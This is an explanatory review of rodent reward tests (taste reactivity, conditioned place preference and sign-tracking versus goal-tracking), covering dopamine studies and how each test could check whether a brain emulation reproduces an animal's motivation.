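- Aversive reactions include gaping, rubbing the chin on the floor, flailing the forelimbs and washing the face.
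- Neutral reactions include ordinary mouth movements and letting the liquid drip out.

The observers count movements differently because some last much longer than others. One reaction can be a single gape, a run of midline tongue protrusions lasting up to two seconds, or up to five seconds of paw licking.

Facial reactions can show whether an animal dislikes a taste or merely avoids it. In 1983 Marcia Pelchat, Grill and colleagues gave three groups of rats a new sugary taste followed by lithium chloride, an electric shock to the feet, or enough lactose to upset the lower gut. All three groups later avoided the sugar to about the same extent, so a preference test would not have told them apart, but only the rats given lithium chloride gaped at it.

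Lick patterns don't perfectly match facial reactions. *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* found smaller lick bursts after lactose too, even in rats that kept drinking. Burst size may therefore fall because an animal has become cautious, even if it likes the taste as much as before.

### Automatic scoring of mouse faces

Scoring video by hand is slow, and in 2020 Nejc Dolensek, Nadine Gogolla and colleagues showed that software could score the facial expressions of mice. They held the mouse's head still, filmed its face, and compared each frame with prototypes of the faces mice made in response to events such as tasting sucrose or quinine. *The COMBO window* used this approach to check whether a skull implant had disturbed facial movement, and all three mice made the expected faces for sucrose and quinine. *Cracking the Valence Code* used both manual and automatic scoring on mice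 given sucrose, weak salt solution, a bitter taste or a tail shock.

These programs rely heavily on the ears, snout and whiskers, whereas the rat test focuses on the tongue, jaw and paws. A high score for pleasure means the face resembles the one mice make when they taste sugar. Some of these facial features also change in response to things other than taste. Le Moëne and Larsson (2023), in *A New Tool for Quantifying Mouse Facial Expressions*, tracked seven features in freely moving mice. The mice opened their eyes wider in response to pleasant tastes, but also to a harmless touch.

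### What a brainstem can do alone

In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Grill and Norgren investigated which parts of the brain produce these reactions by comparing 12 intact rats with 10 decerebrate rats, whose brainstems they had surgically disconnected from the forebrain. The decerebrate rats made no spontaneous movements except grooming and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet they reacted to tastes put in their mouths very similarly to intact rats.

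The brainstem can even adjust reactions to taste according to hunger. In *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, Grill and Norgren found that hungry decerebrate rats accepted a taste they had rejected when full, as intact rats do.

A brainstem alone can therefore pass a simple test of liking. An emulation could have no working accumbens, ventral pallidum or cortex and still lick at sugar, gape at quinine and respond more favourably when hungry. Flies raise a similar problem because they extend the proboscis to sugar by reflex.

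Adding part of the forebrain can make the result worse. Grill and Norgren also tested 10 "thalamic" rats, which had kept the thalamus but lost everything above and in front of it. These rats gaped at every taste, including sugar. Damage to the posterior ventral pallidum alone also abolishes positive reactions and increases aversive ones, according to *Activation of posterior ventral pallidum by bitter taste in mice*. If an emulation gapes at sugar, the fault may lie in forebrain circuits that control the brainstem, rather than in the brainstem itself or the sense of taste.

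Testing the forebrain requires a reaction that depends on it, and learned disgust is the best-established example. Intact rats gape at sugar after it has made them ill, but decerebrate rats don't learn to. *A Subregion of Insular Cortex Is Required for Rapid Taste-Visceral Integration* describes an experiment in which rats tasted sugar repeatedly over 45 minutes as lithium chloride made them ill. Rats with damage to the insular cortex, which receives signals from the tongue and gut, switched from positive to aversive reactions later than intact rats did.

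### Liking without dopamine

In the 1980s most researchers, including Berridge and Robinson, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* recounts how taste reactivity experiments changed their minds.

In the 1998 experiment, researchers injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine fibres and studied the 12 that refused all food throughout the tests. In eight of these, the toxin had removed more than 98% of the dopamine from the neostriatum, the upper part of the striatum. Three of the eight had also lost more than 99% from the accumbens. When a sugar solution entered their mouths, the 12 rats showed as many positive reactions as normal rats, and they showed more when the solution was stronger.

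The decerebrate results raised the possibility that losing dopamine had cut the forebrain's control over the face, leaving the brainstem to produce the reactions by itself. To test this, Berridge and Robinson paired a new sweet taste with lithium chloride three times. The dopamine-depleted rats switched from positive to aversive reactions as strongly as normal rats, which decerebrate rats can't do. Diazepam, a sedative that makes tastes more pleasant, also increased their positive reactions, but this is weaker evidence about the forebrain because such drugs also work when injected into the hindbrain.

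The most severely depleted group contained only three rats, and one of them kept its positive reactions after the illness pairings, although it gaped as well. The results show that rats can react normally to sugar with almost no dopamine in these regions, but Berridge and Robinson acknowledge that dopamine could still play a part in a normal rat's reactions. Removing simulated dopamine from an emulation should therefore stop it eating but preserve its facial reactions and its ability to learn disgust.

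Raising dopamine gives the reverse pattern. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues tested mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than normal outside their cells. The mutants ate and drank more and ran more directly to a sweet reward at the end of a runway, but sugar did not produce more positive facial reactions in them. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* cites this as evidence that dopamine affects wanting but not liking. Rats also eat eagerly during electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, but if anything, they show more aversive reactions to the taste, according to a review by Berridge and Robinson.

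Lick patterns are less useful than facial reactions for separating wanting from liking. Drugs that block dopamine receptors shorten bouts of licking at a spout, even though they don't turn facial reactions from positive to aversive. Berridge and Robinson suggest that a rat drinking from a spout has to want each new lick or bout, whereas a rat receiving fluid through a tube into its mouth doesn't have to make that effort. If an emulation had short licking bouts but normal facial reactions, the fault would more likely be in its dopamine system than in its liking.

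### Small sites that increase liking

Other chemicals do change the facial reactions, but only at particular places in the forebrain. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, injected drugs into the olfactory tubercle, just below the accumbens, and then gave the rats weak sugar water. In 13 rats with injections near the front and middle of the tubercle, a drug that activates opioid receptors raised positive reactions to 173% of the level after a drug-free injection. Orexin, a peptide involved in appetite, raised them to 183%, and muscimol, which inhibits neurons, raised them to 198%.

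The effect depended heavily on the injection site. The zone of raised neural activity around an opioid injection reached only about a quarter of a millimetre, which suggests that the drug acted locally, although activity also rose in some distant regions, including part of the ventral tegmental area. In 12 rats with injections one or two millimetres further to the side, the opioid cut positive reactions to 61%. That decrease is less certain, because the overall comparison of the drugs at that site found no reliable effect. The team tested only one dose of each drug.

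The rats made no facial reactions before the sugar arrived, so the drugs seem to have amplified the response to the taste rather than triggering the movements directly. A test of an emulation would need the same control. If activating the emulation's simulated opioid receptors made its tongue protrude when its mouth was empty, the movement would not be evidence of liking. The emulation would also need the right receptors on the right cells, but a connectome doesn't show which cells have which opioid or dopamine receptors.

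Brain damage can make a change in taste reactions harder to interpret. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* reports that damage to the subthalamic nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia that helps to control movement, reduced rats' tongue protrusions to sugar but not their aversive reactions. The rats may have liked the sugar less, or they may have had trouble moving their tongues. A movement problem limited to the tongue could have spared the aversive reactions because several of them use other muscles.

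### Are the reactions only reflexes?

Critics have long argued that taste reactivity measures how an animal accepts or rejects food rather than pleasure. The decerebrate rats make this objection hard to dismiss. Roy Wise, who had proposed that dopamine produces pleasure, argued that the test added little to other measures of eating.

Berridge and Robinson reply that intake and facial reactions often do not match. Dopamine-depleted rats do not eat but still react positively to sugar, and rats that have eaten their fill refuse more food without gaping at it. The brainstem produces the reflexive movements, but in an intact animal the forebrain helps determine which ones a taste evokes. The same sugar can make a rat lick or gape, depending on whether it once made the rat ill, and a need for salt can reverse the reaction to very salty water.

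Another version of the objection is that these changes affect how the food tastes, so sugar that has made a rat ill might now taste bitter to it. Berridge and Robinson answer with evidence from people, who say that a food they have learned to dislike tastes as sweet as before but is now unpleasant. Hungry people also rate sweet things as more pleasant but no sweeter.

This is a good case that the reactions track the value of a taste to the animal. The effect of hunger is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because hunger also changes the responses of decerebrate rats, so it doesn't show that the forebrain is judging the taste. Berridge and Robinson say that decerebrate rats almost certainly react without feeling any pleasure. For comparing an emulation with its original, it is enough that their reactions change in the same way under the same conditions.

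### What each test requires of an emulation

| Test | Taste input | Body or readout | Effects of drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucrose preference | Sweetness and water | A body that can find and remember two bottles | Hunger, thirst and fullness must change over hours |
| Lick pattern | Sweetness at several strengths | A tongue with realistic timing | Signals from the gut must end the meal |
| Facial reactions | Sweet and bitter | A tongue, jaw and forelimbs, or the neurons that drive them | Few for a single trial |
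| Learned disgust | A new taste | As for facial reactions | Illness signals, and synapses that change with learning |

Taste signals enter the brain through the nucleus of the solitary tract, in the brainstem. Pilato, O'Connell and colleagues (2024, *Electrophysiological responses to appetitive and consummatory behavior*) recorded from single neurons there while rats ate chocolate, peanuts, apple and broccoli, and while they licked pure tastes. Modellers could use recordings like these to check the emulation's taste input before testing its reactions.

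An experimenter could run facial tests without a simulated face by reading the motor neurons that control the tongue and jaw and classifying their activity as licking or gaping. This would avoid errors in the simulated muscles, but the classification rules would have to be based on recordings of muscle activity in living rats during each reaction. If the modellers instead adjusted the rules until the emulation "licked" at sugar and "gaped" at quinine, they would have built the result into the test.

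Even with an accurate readout, an emulation could show the right taste reactions without a reward system. In 2007 Venugopal, Travers and Terman published a computational model of how the mouth switches between the movements of ingestion and rejection. Such a circuit, connected directly to the taste input, could lick at sugar and gape at quinine. Researchers could check for this by disconnecting the emulation's forebrain and repeating the test. The simple reactions should survive, as they do in decerebrate rats, but learned disgust should no longer develop. If it still did, something other than the simulated forebrain would be producing it.

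## Conditioned place preference: returning to where a reward was given

Conditioned place preference tests whether a reward changes where an animal later chooses to go, whereas taste reactions show how it responds while sugar is on its tongue. Experimenters give the animal a reward in one compartment of a box and nothing in another. They then remove the reward, let the animal walk between the compartments, and time how long it stays in each. The animal never has to work for the reward, so weak simulated muscles affect the score less than in the lever tests, but the score depends heavily on memory.

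The reward is usually a drug, although food and mating also work, according to *Conditioned Place Preference* (2009), a chapter on laboratory methods. *Drug-Induced Conditioned Place Preference and Its Practical Use in Substance Use Disorder* (McKendrick and Graziane, 2020) describes a version for people. Volunteers took amphetamine in one room and a placebo in another, and how they felt on the drug predicted how much their liking for the amphetamine room changed.

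### Procedure and score

Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter (2005) used a typical six-day procedure in *Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice*. Their box had a small grey compartment between a black one and a white one, which had different metal floors and smelled of clove or ginger.

1. **Pre-test.** On day 1, the mouse explores the whole box for 25 minutes.
2. **Pairing.** On days 3 to 5, the experimenters inject the mouse with saline each morning and shut it in one large compartment for 25 minutes. Each afternoon they inject it with morphine and shut it in the other.
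3. **Test.** On day 6, the mouse explores the whole box again without morphine.

Laboratories calculate the score in different ways. Some take the test time in the paired compartment and subtract either the pre-test time there or the test time in the unpaired compartment. Others divide the test time in the paired compartment by the total time in both. An emulation given the same test as the mouse it was based on might be slow to leave the centre, where each session starts.

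| Seconds, out of 1,500 | Mouse | Slow emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-test: paired side, other side, centre | 600, 660, 240 | 380, 420, 700 |
| Test: paired side, other side, centre | 840, 420, 240 | 540, 270, 690 |
| Gain on the paired side | 240 | 160 |
| Paired side minus other side, at test | 420 | 270 |
| Paired side's share of the two, at test | 67% | 67% |

The emulation's preference is about a third weaker than the mouse's by the first two scores and equal to it by the share. Hnasko's team used the share, but they would have excluded this emulation after the pre-test for spending more than 45% of its time in the centre. A box with no centre would not solve the problem, since a slow animal would tend to stay in whichever compartment it started in.

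Many animals prefer one compartment before any training. In a biased design, experimenters give the drug in the compartment each animal likes less, which leaves more room for the score to rise. In an unbiased design, they assign compartments regardless of each animal's preference, or balance the groups so that preferences cancel out.

McKendrick and Graziane cite evidence that the choice makes no difference with morphine, but it can with other drugs. *Conditioned Place Preference* describes an experiment in which nicotine produced a preference when rats received it on the side they initially liked less, but had no effect when they received it on the side they liked more. The nicotine may have been rewarding, or it may only have made an unpleasant place more tolerable. *Importance of GluA1 Subunit-Containing AMPA Glutamate Receptors for Morphine State-Dependency* reports that mice lacking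 part of a glutamate receptor had a weaker preference for cocaine only when both the box and the assignment were biased.

Animals may also spend more time in a disliked compartment simply because they have got used to it. A group that receives saline on both sides shows how large this effect is. The unbiased design is safer for an emulation. If poor simulated eyesight reversed the emulation's initial preference, a biased design would put its reward on the opposite side from the original animal's.

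### Faults that look like indifference

To show a preference, an animal has to tell the compartments apart, respond to the reward during pairing, retain the association for at least a day, recall it at the test and move enough to choose. A fault at any of these steps can produce a score of zero.

Too much movement can hide a preference as well as too little. If a is the rate at which an animal leaves the paired side and b is the rate at which it leaves the other, and the centre is ignored, its expected share of time on the paired side is

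share = b / (a + b)

A mouse that stays an average of 20 seconds per visit on the paired side and 10 on the other leaves them at rates of 0.05 and 0.1 per second, so it spends 67% of its time on the paired side. If an emulation has the same attraction to the paired side but is restless, and this adds 0.2 per second to both rates, its share falls to 0.3/0.55, or 55%. An emulation with a tenth of the mouse's rates would still average 67%, but it would make only about five round trips in 25 minutes, so a single test would be very noisy.

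Gremel and Cunningham (2007), in *Role of test activity in ethanol-induced disruption of place preference expression*, found an effect like the restless emulation's. They trained two strains of mice to associate one type of floor with alcohol, then injected some of them with alcohol again just before the test. The injection abolished the preference in DBA/2J mice, which alcohol makes very active, but not in NZB/B1NJ mice, which it stimulates much less. Failed recall is unlikely to explain this, since animals usually remember better in the state in which they learned. The strains differ in other ways too, but among DBA/2J mice that preferred the alcohol floor, the more active ones had weaker preferences even without alcohol at the test.

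Movement counts from the test would expose both faults. The counts should cover the pre-test too, because a place paired with a drug can by itself make an animal hyperactive. Novelty also makes animals more active. Gremel and Cunningham cite an experiment in which rats trained in small compartments failed to show their morphine preference in a larger test space. Several days of free exploration before training reduce this problem, and an emulation would need those days in its simulated box even if the original animal knew the real box well.

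Adding a second type of cue can show whether an animal has trouble telling the compartments apart. C57BL/6J mice usually show little preference for places paired with alcohol, and researchers commonly concluded that they find alcohol less rewarding. Cunningham and Shields, in *Effects of multi-modal cues on conditioned place preference*, trained some of these mice in the dark with only floor texture as a cue. In one experiment, this group showed no reliable preference on any of three tests. Another group, trained in the light with patterned walls and each floor confined to its own half of the box, showed a clear preference after four pairings. The groups were about equally active at that test, so restlessness doesn't explain the difference. The choice of cues may therefore partly explain why the strain has seemed indifferent to alcohol.

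### When the learning is at fault

Mice without delta opioid receptors still seem to value morphine, even though they don't return to the place where they received it. *Deletion of the δ opioid receptor gene impairs place conditioning* reports that these mice learned to work for morphine normally and reached the same breakpoints as other mice. They also failed to avoid a place where lithium had made them ill, so their problem was not specific to reward.

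Place aversion is a useful control for the same reason when testing an emulation. If the emulation learns to avoid a bad place but not to return to a good one, the fault is probably in its response to the reward. If it learns neither, the experimenters should check its memory and senses first.

The mutants' difficulty was at least partly in recall. In *Cues Predicting Drug or Food Reward Restore Morphine-Induced Place Conditioning in Mice*, Le Merrer, Faget and colleagues (2012) gave mice morphine at one time of day and saline at another. The mutants preferred the morphine compartment when tested at the morphine hour but not at the saline hour, whereas normal mice preferred it at both. A dose of morphine before the test restored the preference, and so did a noise the mutants had heard during the morphine sessions. A noise that had signalled food also worked, which is hard to explain as a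 reminder of morphine, so expecting any reward may have been enough. The groups were small, with three to five mice of each sex.

An emulation could fail the same way if its simulated body had no daily rhythm, or if the original animal was hungry during training and the emulation was not. Researchers should reproduce the internal state the animal had during training before they conclude that a memory is missing.

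The timing of the reward also affects the preference. When Cunningham and Prather kept mice on the alcohol-paired floor for 5, 15 or 30 minutes after each injection, the mice later spent 83%, 74% and 66% of the test on it. With cocaine, a delay can reverse the result. McKendrick and Graziane describe rats that preferred a place they entered within five minutes of an injection but avoided one they entered after 15 minutes. If the simulated body absorbed or cleared a drug at the wrong speed, an accurate brain emulation could learn to avoid a place that the original animal preferred.

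Animals in chronic pain come to prefer a place where they received a painkiller, so a preference can reflect relief rather than pleasure. An emulation without the pain would have no relief to remember, so its lack of preference would be weak evidence about its reward circuits.

### Place preference without dopamine

The best-known attempt to separate these requirements used mice that can't make dopamine. They barely move or eat, and survive only with daily injections of L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. By 18 to 24 hours after an injection, their brain dopamine falls to around 1% of normal. In an ordinary place preference test they would sit still and show no preference, even if they found morphine rewarding.

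Hnasko and colleagues worked around this problem by giving the mice caffeine before the pre-test and the test. Caffeine makes these mice move without dopamine, and it raised their activity to about 45% of that of normal mice. During the pairing sessions, the mice had no caffeine and almost no dopamine. The team used 8 to 13 mice of each kind at each dose.

| Morphine dose during pairing | Given before pre-test and test | Preference in mice without dopamine |
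|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg/kg | Caffeine | None detected |
| 5 mg/kg | Caffeine | Similar to normal mice |
| 10 mg/kg | Caffeine | Similar to normal mice |
| 2.5 mg/kg | L-dopa | Present |

At the two higher doses, the mice learned where they had received morphine even though they had almost no dopamine at the time. Mice given the lowest dose must also have learned something during pairing, because they showed a preference when L-dopa restored their dopamine only for the pre-test and test. The team concluded that dopamine helps an animal seek a reward but is not essential for enjoying it or learning where it was. This fits Berridge and Robinson's distinction between wanting and liking. However, the comparison at the lowest dose is weaker evidence than the main result, because L-dopa restores movement as well as motivation and the comparison included only 10 mice given caffeine and 8 given L-dopa.

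One objection is that the mice may have developed other ways of processing reward over their lifetimes. The team thought this unlikely, because daily L-dopa restored dopamine signalling for about eight hours and the mice still could not eat without it. But the team's next experiment made compensation look more plausible. *Cocaine-Conditioned Place Preference by Dopamine-Deficient Mice Is Mediated by Serotonin*, by Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter, reports that the mice also preferred a place paired with cocaine, though only at doses of 7.5 and 10 milligrams per kilogram, whereas normal mice did so at doses from 5 to 15.

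The preference had a different mechanism in the mutants. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor abolished the preference in normal mice but not in the mutants. Fluoxetine, an antidepressant that raises serotonin, produced a preference in the mutants but not in normal mice. Blocking certain serotonin receptors abolished the mutants' preference for cocaine. The team suggested that the daily surges of dopamine from L-dopa might have altered the serotonin system.

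A normal mouse and a mouse without dopamine can both pass the test at 10 milligrams per kilogram. An emulation could likewise match its original's score through the wrong chemistry. Testing several doses, and repeating the test with a receptor blocked, would be much more likely to reveal the fault than testing one dose alone.

The timing of the L-dopa also limits what the experiments show. In the cocaine experiments, the mice could receive it as little as an hour after a pairing session, when the brain may still be storing the memory. The preference remained in a version with a three-hour wait, but dopamine could still have helped at a later stage of storage. The experiments therefore show that an animal can learn the association with almost no dopamine during the reward, but not that it can learn it without dopamine altogether.

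Other methods give conflicting results. The review *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* describes an experiment in which destroying dopamine fibres in the accumbens prevented a preference for morphine. In another, dopamine mattered only in animals that were already dependent on opioids. Hnasko and colleagues argue that results from drugs that block dopamine receptors are hard to interpret, because many of these drugs make a place unpleasant or interfere with learning. In Yan, Rizak and colleagues (2015), *Severe dopaminergic neuron loss in rhesus monkey brain*, monkeys with mild Parkinsonian symptoms developed and kept a normal preference for morphine, but kept it less well once their symptoms were severe. Severe symptoms also impair movement, so this doesn't settle whether the preference depends on dopamine.

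Researchers still disagree about dopamine's role in addiction to opioids in general. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) reject the view that dopamine has little to do with opioid addiction. The mouse results are compatible with their position.

The mice's performance also depends on the task. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) found in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* that caffeine-treated mice without dopamine did not prefer a lever that earned food to one that did nothing. An emulation with faulty dopamine might therefore return to a rewarded place and still fail lever tests.

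If researchers switch off dopamine in an emulation of a normal animal, the emulation will have had no time to compensate for the loss. Its results should therefore be compared with those of normal animals given a sudden dopamine blockade, and they may differ from those of mutants. *Dopamine Signaling in reward-related behaviors* reports, for example, that blocking D1 dopamine receptors with a drug prevented cocaine place preference, yet mice born without those receptors showed it normally.

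### Training the animal before the scan

Researchers could train a mouse, map its brain and give the emulation only the final test. If the emulation goes to the compartment where the mouse received the reward, the scan has preserved the value the mouse learned to place on that compartment. The emulation's synapses don't have to change during the test, so even a model with fixed connections could pass.

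The original animal should take the test once before it dies, to provide a score for comparison. Repeated tests would gradually extinguish the preference, because the animal would visit the place without getting the reward. The emulation can be tested repeatedly, since experimenters can restore its saved state after every run.

The simulated box must closely resemble the real one. If the original mouse learned to associate the smell of clove with morphine, the interface must make simulated clove excite the same smell neurons that real clove did. A good control is to scan two mice that received the reward in opposite compartments. Their emulations should prefer opposite sides, whereas a bias in the simulated box would push both toward the same side.

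If the emulation shows no preference, the scan may have missed the synaptic strengths that stored it, the emulation may not recognize the box, or its internal state may be wrong. Researchers could check whether the emulation still avoids a place where the original animal was ill, or remembers a route through a maze. If those memories are intact and only the preference for the rewarded place is missing, a motivational fault becomes more likely.

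The emulation could pass by going to the compartment where the reward was given even if sugar or morphine no longer had any effect on it, because no reward is present during the test.

### Training the emulation

The alternative is to scan an untrained mouse and put its emulation through the pairings. This tests whether a reward can still create a new preference, which requires a working response to the reward and synapses that change with experience. *Transfer of Neuroplasticity from Nucleus Accumbens Core to Shell* reports that such synaptic changes in the accumbens are necessary for cocaine reward, as measured by place preference. The simulation would also have to run through the hours after each session, since memories take time to consolidate.

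Morphine would be a demanding reward to simulate because the emulation would need opioid receptors on the right cells. The drug is thought to act largely by quieting neurons that inhibit dopamine neurons. Modellers could excite the dopamine neurons directly instead, but they would then be deciding what counts as a reward, and the test would cover only the learning that follows. Simulating sugar on the tongue would also test whether the emulation's circuitry turns a sweet taste into a reward signal.

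Experimenters could copy the untrained emulation and reward one copy on the left, another on the right and a third not at all. Unlike any group of living mice, the copies would start with identical brains. If neither rewarded copy formed a preference, it might not have responded to the reward, or it might have failed to learn where the reward was given. Taste reactions during the pairing sessions would help check the response to the reward, and a place aversion test would help check learning. Flies allow a similar comparison, with odours instead of compartments.

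Using both designs narrows down the fault:

| Preference from before the scan | New preference after training | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | No fault detected |
| Present | Absent | Response to the reward, or plasticity |
| Absent | Present | Stored synaptic strengths, familiar cues or internal state at recall |
| Absent | Absent | Senses and movement first, then everything else |

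An emulation might lose the original mouse's learned preferences but still be able to form new ones. It could then pass for a healthy mouse of the same strain, but it would no longer want to go where the original had learned to go.

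## Sign-tracking and goal-tracking: same movements, different targets

An animal with a poor memory can fail to show a place preference it has, but another test measures attraction to a cue while the cue is in front of the animal. A lever slides out of the wall, and a few seconds later a food pellet drops into a nearby tray, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, still hurry to the lever and gnaw it, while others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait.

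Dogs differ in much the same way. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment from the 1930s in which a bell rang before feeding time. Some dogs approached the bell and then backed up to eat, while others glanced at it and then stared at the food pan.

### Scoring the task

Flagel, Clark and colleagues used a typical procedure in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011). Their rats first learned to collect banana-flavoured pellets from the tray. Then, in each training session, a lit lever came out 25 times, about 90 seconds apart on average. Each time, it stayed out for eight seconds, and a pellet arrived as soon as it withdrew. The lever moved so easily that most contacts counted as presses.

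Most rats visit both the lever and the tray, so researchers need a score for the balance between them. The Pavlovian Conditioned Approach index, which Meyer and colleagues devised, is the average of three measures taken while the lever is out:

response bias = (lever presses − tray entries) / (lever presses + tray entries)

probability difference = share of trials with a press − share of trials with a tray entry

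latency score = (average delay before entering the tray − average delay before pressing the lever) / 8

The 8 is the number of seconds the lever stays out. Each measure runs from −1, for a rat that responds only to the tray, to +1, for one that responds only to the lever. Meyer and colleagues average the scores from the fourth and fifth sessions. They call rats that average +0.5 or above sign-trackers, those at −0.5 or below goal-trackers, and the rest intermediate.

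The table shows one session for an invented rat and two faulty emulations of it. One emulation has the right preferences but moves slowly, and the other's paws often miss the lever.

| | Rat | Slow emulation | Emulation that misses the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever presses, tray entries | 90, 10 | 45, 5 | 15, 10 |
| Trials with a press, with an entry (of 25) | 24, 6 | 24, 6 | 10, 6 |
| Delay to lever, to tray (seconds) | 2, 6.4 | 4, 7.2 | 6, 6.4 |
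| Response bias | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability difference | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Latency score | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Index | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

The slow emulation makes half as many presses as the rat but gets nearly the same index, because every part of the index compares responses to the lever with responses to the tray. A progressive-ratio test would have given it a much lower breakpoint. A fault that affects only the lever is more serious, since it turns a sign-tracker into an intermediate.

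### Why the difference is probably motivational

Sign-trackers and goal-trackers both notice the lever. *Cortico-striatal action control inherent of opponent cognitive-motivational styles* (2025) cites consistent evidence that all rats turn towards the lever when it appears, although only some approach it.

Both types also learn that the lever predicts food. Meyer and colleagues found that goal-trackers went to the tray more and more while the lever was out, and less and less between trials. The two types learned at about the same speed, and they don't differ systematically in learning other tasks for food.

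Both types of rat can make the movements that either response requires. Sign-trackers go to the tray to eat once the lever has retracted, and intermediate rats often visit both the lever and the tray within the same eight seconds. Goal-trackers also nibble and sniff the tray much as sign-trackers nibble and sniff the lever.

Few other motivation tests rule out so many explanations for a mismatch between an animal and its emulation. If a rat gnaws the lever, but its emulation looks at the lever, goes straight to the food tray and gnaws that, then the emulation can see, remember, walk and bite, and it differs from the rat in which object attracts it.

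### Dopamine in the two types

Flagel and colleagues worked mainly with two lines of rats, one bred to be active in unfamiliar surroundings and the other to be inactive. Rats from the active line reliably become sign-trackers and those from the inactive line goal-trackers, so the team knew before training which type each rat would be.

The researchers recorded dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens over six sessions, in five rats from each line. If dopamine signals the prediction error δ, its release should shift from the pellet to the lever as a rat learns that the lever predicts food. Both lines learned this equally well, so both should have shown the shift.

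In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew during training and the response to the pellet shrank. In the goal-trackers, the pellet still triggered dopamine release at the end of training, and the response to the lever did not reliably grow. Ordinary laboratory rats, six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers, showed the same two patterns, so selective breeding had not created the difference.

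The team then gave rats the dopamine blocker flupenthixol before each of the first seven sessions. Neither line showed its usual approach behaviour while on the drug. In the eighth session, without the drug, 16 goal-trackers went to the tray as readily as goal-trackers that had never received it, which means they had been learning during the earlier sessions. The 22 rats from the sign-tracking line still did not approach the lever, so blocking dopamine seems to have prevented them from learning to want it.

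One weakness of the drug experiment is that it used only the bred lines. The active line is more sensitive to drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, so the same dose of a blocker may have affected the two lines differently. But more precise methods give a similar result. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, cites work in which researchers used light to silence midbrain dopamine neurons only while the cue was present. This disrupted the learning of sign-tracking but not goal-tracking.

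The sign-trackers that learned under flupenthixol did not become goal-trackers. This suggests that an emulated sign-tracker that learns without working dopamine should show little eagerness to approach either the lever or the tray. If it becomes an eager goal-tracker instead, it probably has some other fault, perhaps in its vision or paw control.

### Later evidence

Recordings from single neurons partly support the dopamine results. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* (2019) reports that accumbens neurons in sign-trackers, but not in goal-trackers, responded less and less to the food, even within the first session. Dopamine in the accumbens core still contributes to sign-tracking after long training, according to *Long-lasting contribution of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core*.

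Differences in dopamine receptor sensitivity may explain some of the variation between rats. In *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach*, Amissah, Tripi and colleagues (2025) sorted rats by how strongly they reacted to quinpirole, a drug that activates D2 dopamine receptors. The more sensitive rats sign-tracked more. If modellers gave every emulation the same typical receptors, they might erase part of what made one rat a sign-tracker and another a goal-tracker.

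Goal-tracking has its own circuitry. *Chemogenetic Inhibition of Lateral Hypothalamus Inputs to the Paraventricular Thalamus Reduces Goal-Tracking* (2026) reports that inhibiting a pathway from the hypothalamus to the thalamus made rats go to the tray less when the lever appeared, but did not change their approaches to the lever. The effect depended on the type of rat, occurring in what the paper's title calls "a behaviorally flexible subgroup". An emulation could therefore lose goal-tracking through a fault unrelated to the lever's attraction.

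Sign-trackers and goal-trackers may not be two separate kinds of rat. In *The Nature of Phenotypic Variation in Pavlovian Conditioning*, Iliescu, Hall and colleagues (2018) changed the rules after training, for example by switching which of two levers predicted food. In both groups, visits to the food tray adjusted more readily than contacts with the levers. Every rat seems to have both learning processes, and the types differ in which one dominates.

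### One number for two kinds of rat

A computational model by Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, works on this principle. It combines two learning systems. One, the "model-based" system, learns which events follow which actions and calculates the best route to the food, which is straight to the tray. The other gives a value to each object, such as the lever or the tray, and uses prediction errors to adjust that value whenever the rat attends to the object.

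The object values come to favour the lever because of what happens between trials. The lever is visible only when food is on its way. The tray is always there, and a rat that checks it between trials finds it empty, which lowers its value. The model then scores each possible action as

score = (1 − ω) × calculated value + ω × value of the object

The calculated value is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the object values count. Lesaint and colleagues convert the scores into probabilities with a formula like the one for effort choices.

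Suppose that the calculated value is 0 for going to the tray and −0.2 for the detour to the lever, and that the object values are 0.5 for the tray and 0.9 for the lever. The lever's score then exceeds the tray's by

D = 0.6ω − 0.2

With β = 10, the probability of choosing the lever over the tray is 1 / (1 + e^(−10D)). Lesaint and colleagues fitted the weights in this table to data from real rats, but the other numbers are invented.

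| Type of rat | ω | D | Chance of going to the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-tracker | 0.499 | 0.10 | 73% |
| Intermediate | 0.276 | −0.03 | 41% |
| Goal-tracker | 0.048 | −0.17 | 15% |

Their best fits also changed other settings, such as the learning rate. But when they varied only ω, the model still reproduced the three types and the different dopamine patterns.

The model also explains the flupenthixol results. The drug weakens the prediction errors, so the lever never gains value. The model-based system doesn't use those errors, so it learns as usual. The drug also makes choices more random, which hides this learning until the drug wears off.

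Lesaint and colleagues tried other pairs of learning systems. Three reproduced the rats' approaches to the lever and tray, but not the drug results. A program with no neurons can match a rat's behaviour in this task once someone has chosen the right ω, so repeating the training with simulated dopamine receptors blocked would be a much stricter test of an emulation than comparing the index alone.

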